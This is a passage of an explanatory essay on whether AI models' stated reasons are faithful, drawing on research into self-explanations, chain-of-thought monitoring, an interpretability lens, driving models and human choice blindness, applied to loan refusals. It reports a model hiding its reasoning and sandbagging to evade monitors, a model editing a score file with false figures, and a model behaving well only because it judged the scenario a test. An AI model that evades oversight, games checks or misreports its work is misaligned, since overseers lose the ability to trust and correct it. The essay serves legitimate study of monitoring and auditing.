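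This is good evidence that a language model's account of how it decides can be informative. Such an account would still be a poor basis for a refusal letter. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and even 0.75 leaves 44% unexplained. An applicant could easily receive a letter that overstated the effect of her missed payments and understated the effect of her postcode.

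### Explanations that help predict other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns its definition of faithfulness, as help in predicting related answers, into a test that doesn't require knowing the weights. Another language model acts as the observer and predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

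$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers predict 80% of answers correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also reports positive results from similar experiments with people as well as models.

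Most of that gain doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the new explanation was nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference is real, though, and a model's own explanation was more useful in every family of models.

Some explanations also made predictions worse, and between 5% and 15% led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. It chose the option that killed the men both times, so the stated principle matched its first answer only by coincidence. The average gain on moral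 dilemmas like this one was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. The explanations were least informative for morally contentious decisions, where people may want reasons most.

### Reasoning that the model needs

A model can use a short hint without writing anything about it, but it can't do every calculation this way. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, much as a person does long division on paper. Deleting those results, or changing a figure in them, should then change the answer. Reasons that come after a decision can't have helped to produce it, so the decision would have been the same without them.

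METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests how much this matters. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's hint tests with hard mathematics questions that the models couldn't solve or guess. It wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some gave the answer outright, while others were puzzles that a model could solve only by writing out its reasoning. One puzzle was an email exchange containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, and the answer to the mathematics question was the riddle's answer plus four.

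METR collected 21,272 runs in which a model used a clue that required written reasoning. In only three did the model plausibly neither show the main steps nor mention the clue. METR's standard for faithful reasoning is looser than Anthropic's. If the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7, METR counts the reasoning as faithful because it shows the calculation. By a strict standard the reasoning is false because there was no dream, but an auditor could still work out where the answer came from.

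METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning and judge whether the answer came from a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. That false positive rate limits its use where cheating is rare. Among 10,000 runs with 10 cheats, a detector with these rates would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 380 runs that involved no cheating.

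These results are more reassuring about elaborate schemes than about ordinary prejudice. Planning a fraud takes many steps, so a model would probably have to write some of them down. But a model can mark down an applicant because of her first name without any intermediate steps, as easily as it can use a hint that states the answer. METR also found that models often failed to mention such simple hints. Its detector still caught nearly all of those runs, but it looked for answers without a proper solution behind them, and a biased refusal can come with a plausible justification.

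### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that hides more

METR's experiments used models from 2025, and what a model writes can change with the next version. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's *monitorability*, or how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the longer documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

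OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit METR's argument.

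OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the system that raised those flags relied partly on reading the reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

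### Checking reasons against internal activity

One such method, the Jacobian lens, reads the network's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. As a model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers, and the model computes the next token from the final list. The lens estimates which words the numbers in an earlier layer would tend to make the model write, now or later.

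To build it, the researchers measured how small changes to the numbers *h* at layer ℓ affect the numbers in the final layer, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The auditor multiplies the numbers from a new case by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual last step to give every word in the vocabulary a score, then reads the highest-scoring words. The averaging separates what a pattern generally disposes the model to write from the pattern's use in one particular prompt.

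A word on this list might accompany a decision without affecting it, so the researchers also swapped patterns and checked whether the output changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" partway through, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In this kind of counterfactual, the auditor changes the model's internal state instead of its input.

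Anthropic has used the lens to look for reasons that a model doesn't write down. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could have blackmailed an executive but never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. After the researchers switched off patterns like these, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. An auditor who saw only the original runs might have credited the model for good behaviour that depended partly on it having classified the scenario as a test.

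Anthropic's reading of these words is an inference, since "manipulation" could refer to deceiving someone or to editing data. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the patterns it picks out account for less than a tenth of the network's activity.

The last of these limits is the most serious for audits. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The language clearly affected what it wrote by a route the swap didn't touch. So a bank that found no trace of "woman" in the lens could not conclude that the applicant's sex had no effect. Changing her sex in the file and running the model again would be a better test.

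### Cars that write a reason before steering

Driving software can also write reasons. NVIDIA's Alpamayo takes in camera images and the car's recent movements, writes a sentence linking a driving decision to its causes, and then produces a path. A passenger might read that the car is stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that build on chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

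Alpamayo's path may not depend on the reason it writes. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a separate component produces the path from the language model's internal record of everything processed so far. That record covers the images as well as the written reason, so the path can follow the images directly. Training might encourage this. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that a model scored only on its path during training tends to ignore its own reasoning, because going straight from images to a path is easier than writing a reason and then following it. NVIDIA's paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), describes a training stage meant to make the reasoning and the path agree.

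Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reason governs the path in four driving models, including two versions of Alpamayo. They kept the images fixed and edited the written reason. For example, they changed "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" to a statement that the way was clear and the car should continue. Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

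$$\Delta = d_{\text{changed meaning}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

where *d* is how far the path moves from the original. If the false reason moved the path by 0.6 metres and the paraphrase moved it by 0.5, only 0.1 metres would be due to the meaning. (These distances are invented.) For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. They found that changing the meaning had little effect by comparison.

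This may be good for safety. If the cameras show a pedestrian but the text describes an empty road, the car should follow the cameras. But then the text doesn't steer the car, so an investigator can't treat it as the cause of what the car did.

A stated reason could still be accurate without affecting the driving, if the car stopped because of the pedestrian and the sentence correctly reported it. Manalu and colleagues therefore also edited the images. They removed the object that the model had named, such as the pedestrian, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. If the car had stopped for the pedestrian, both the reason and the path should change. This is the better test of the explanation because it examines the claim about the road. From both experiments, they conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving.

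Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *CausalDriveBench* that a model that understands a scene better doesn't necessarily drive through it better. They asked 13 models which objects affect a car's behaviour. At a green light, for instance, the light matters now, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb might matter soon, and a parked car to one side doesn't matter. The best model got 70.6% right, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better than the others at predicting how the car's path should change if the scene were different. Most models either over-reacted to the imagined change or kept to the path they had predicted for the original scene. The artificial task could explain some of this, because the imagined scenes can't be filmed and the researchers had to construct the correct paths themselves.

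Engineers are trying to link models' stated reasons more closely to their actions. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to check, while the car is driving, whether the planned path matches the written reason. This could catch a car that writes "stop" and accelerates, but a match doesn't show that the reason produced the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a model during training for reasoning that a second program rates as faithful. The model may just learn what the second program accepts, so someone still has to run tests like those of Manalu and colleagues after training.

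After a crash, investigators would therefore still need a log as detailed as Uber's. Even a faithful stated reason might be too vague to help them. For example, the same reason could be true of both the careful car and the crash-seeking one.

### People misreport their reasons too

Long before researchers tested language models with planted hints, psychologists found similar failures in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all said no.

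Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make them, so an observer could give much the same explanation. The experiments with swapped explanations suggest something similar about language models, since an outsider's explanation was nearly as useful as the model's own.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

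If loan officers are like the people in these experiments, an applicant who receives unfaithful reasons from a machine may be no worse off than before. The experiments don't quite show that, because they involve quick choices that nobody has to defend. An officer who works through a checklist and writes down each step is more like a model that needs its written reasoning to reach an answer. Plunkett and colleagues also note that people can sometimes explain their decisions accurately. But the cases that matter most to a rejected applicant are those where a name or an accent changed the decision, and the shoppers' denials give little reason to trust an officer who says it didn't.

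Courts keep a judge off a case involving a company she owns shares in, rather than relying on her to say whether the shares affected her ruling. Similarly, an institution using a language model can remove an applicant's name from the file before the model processes it. This prevents the name from affecting the decision, whether or not the model would have listed it as a reason.

Whether machines should face a stricter standard than people depends on what the standard is for. A bank choosing between a model and its loan officers should put both through the same test. Suppose changing the name on a file reverses 2% of the model's decisions and 6% of the officers'. If the bank then rejected the model because its written reasons are sometimes false, more applicants would get a biased decision, and the officers' explanations would probably be no more accurate.

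A stricter standard is easier to defend for the applicant's letter because the model's decision can be rerun, unlike the judge's decision in Loomis. The bank can remove one missed payment, run the model 100 times, and see how often it still refuses. The bank may also use the same model for every applicant, so one hidden bias could affect far more people than a single officer's would. If removing the missed payments hardly changes the result, the bank shouldn't send a letter that blames them, even if the model stated that reason confidently.
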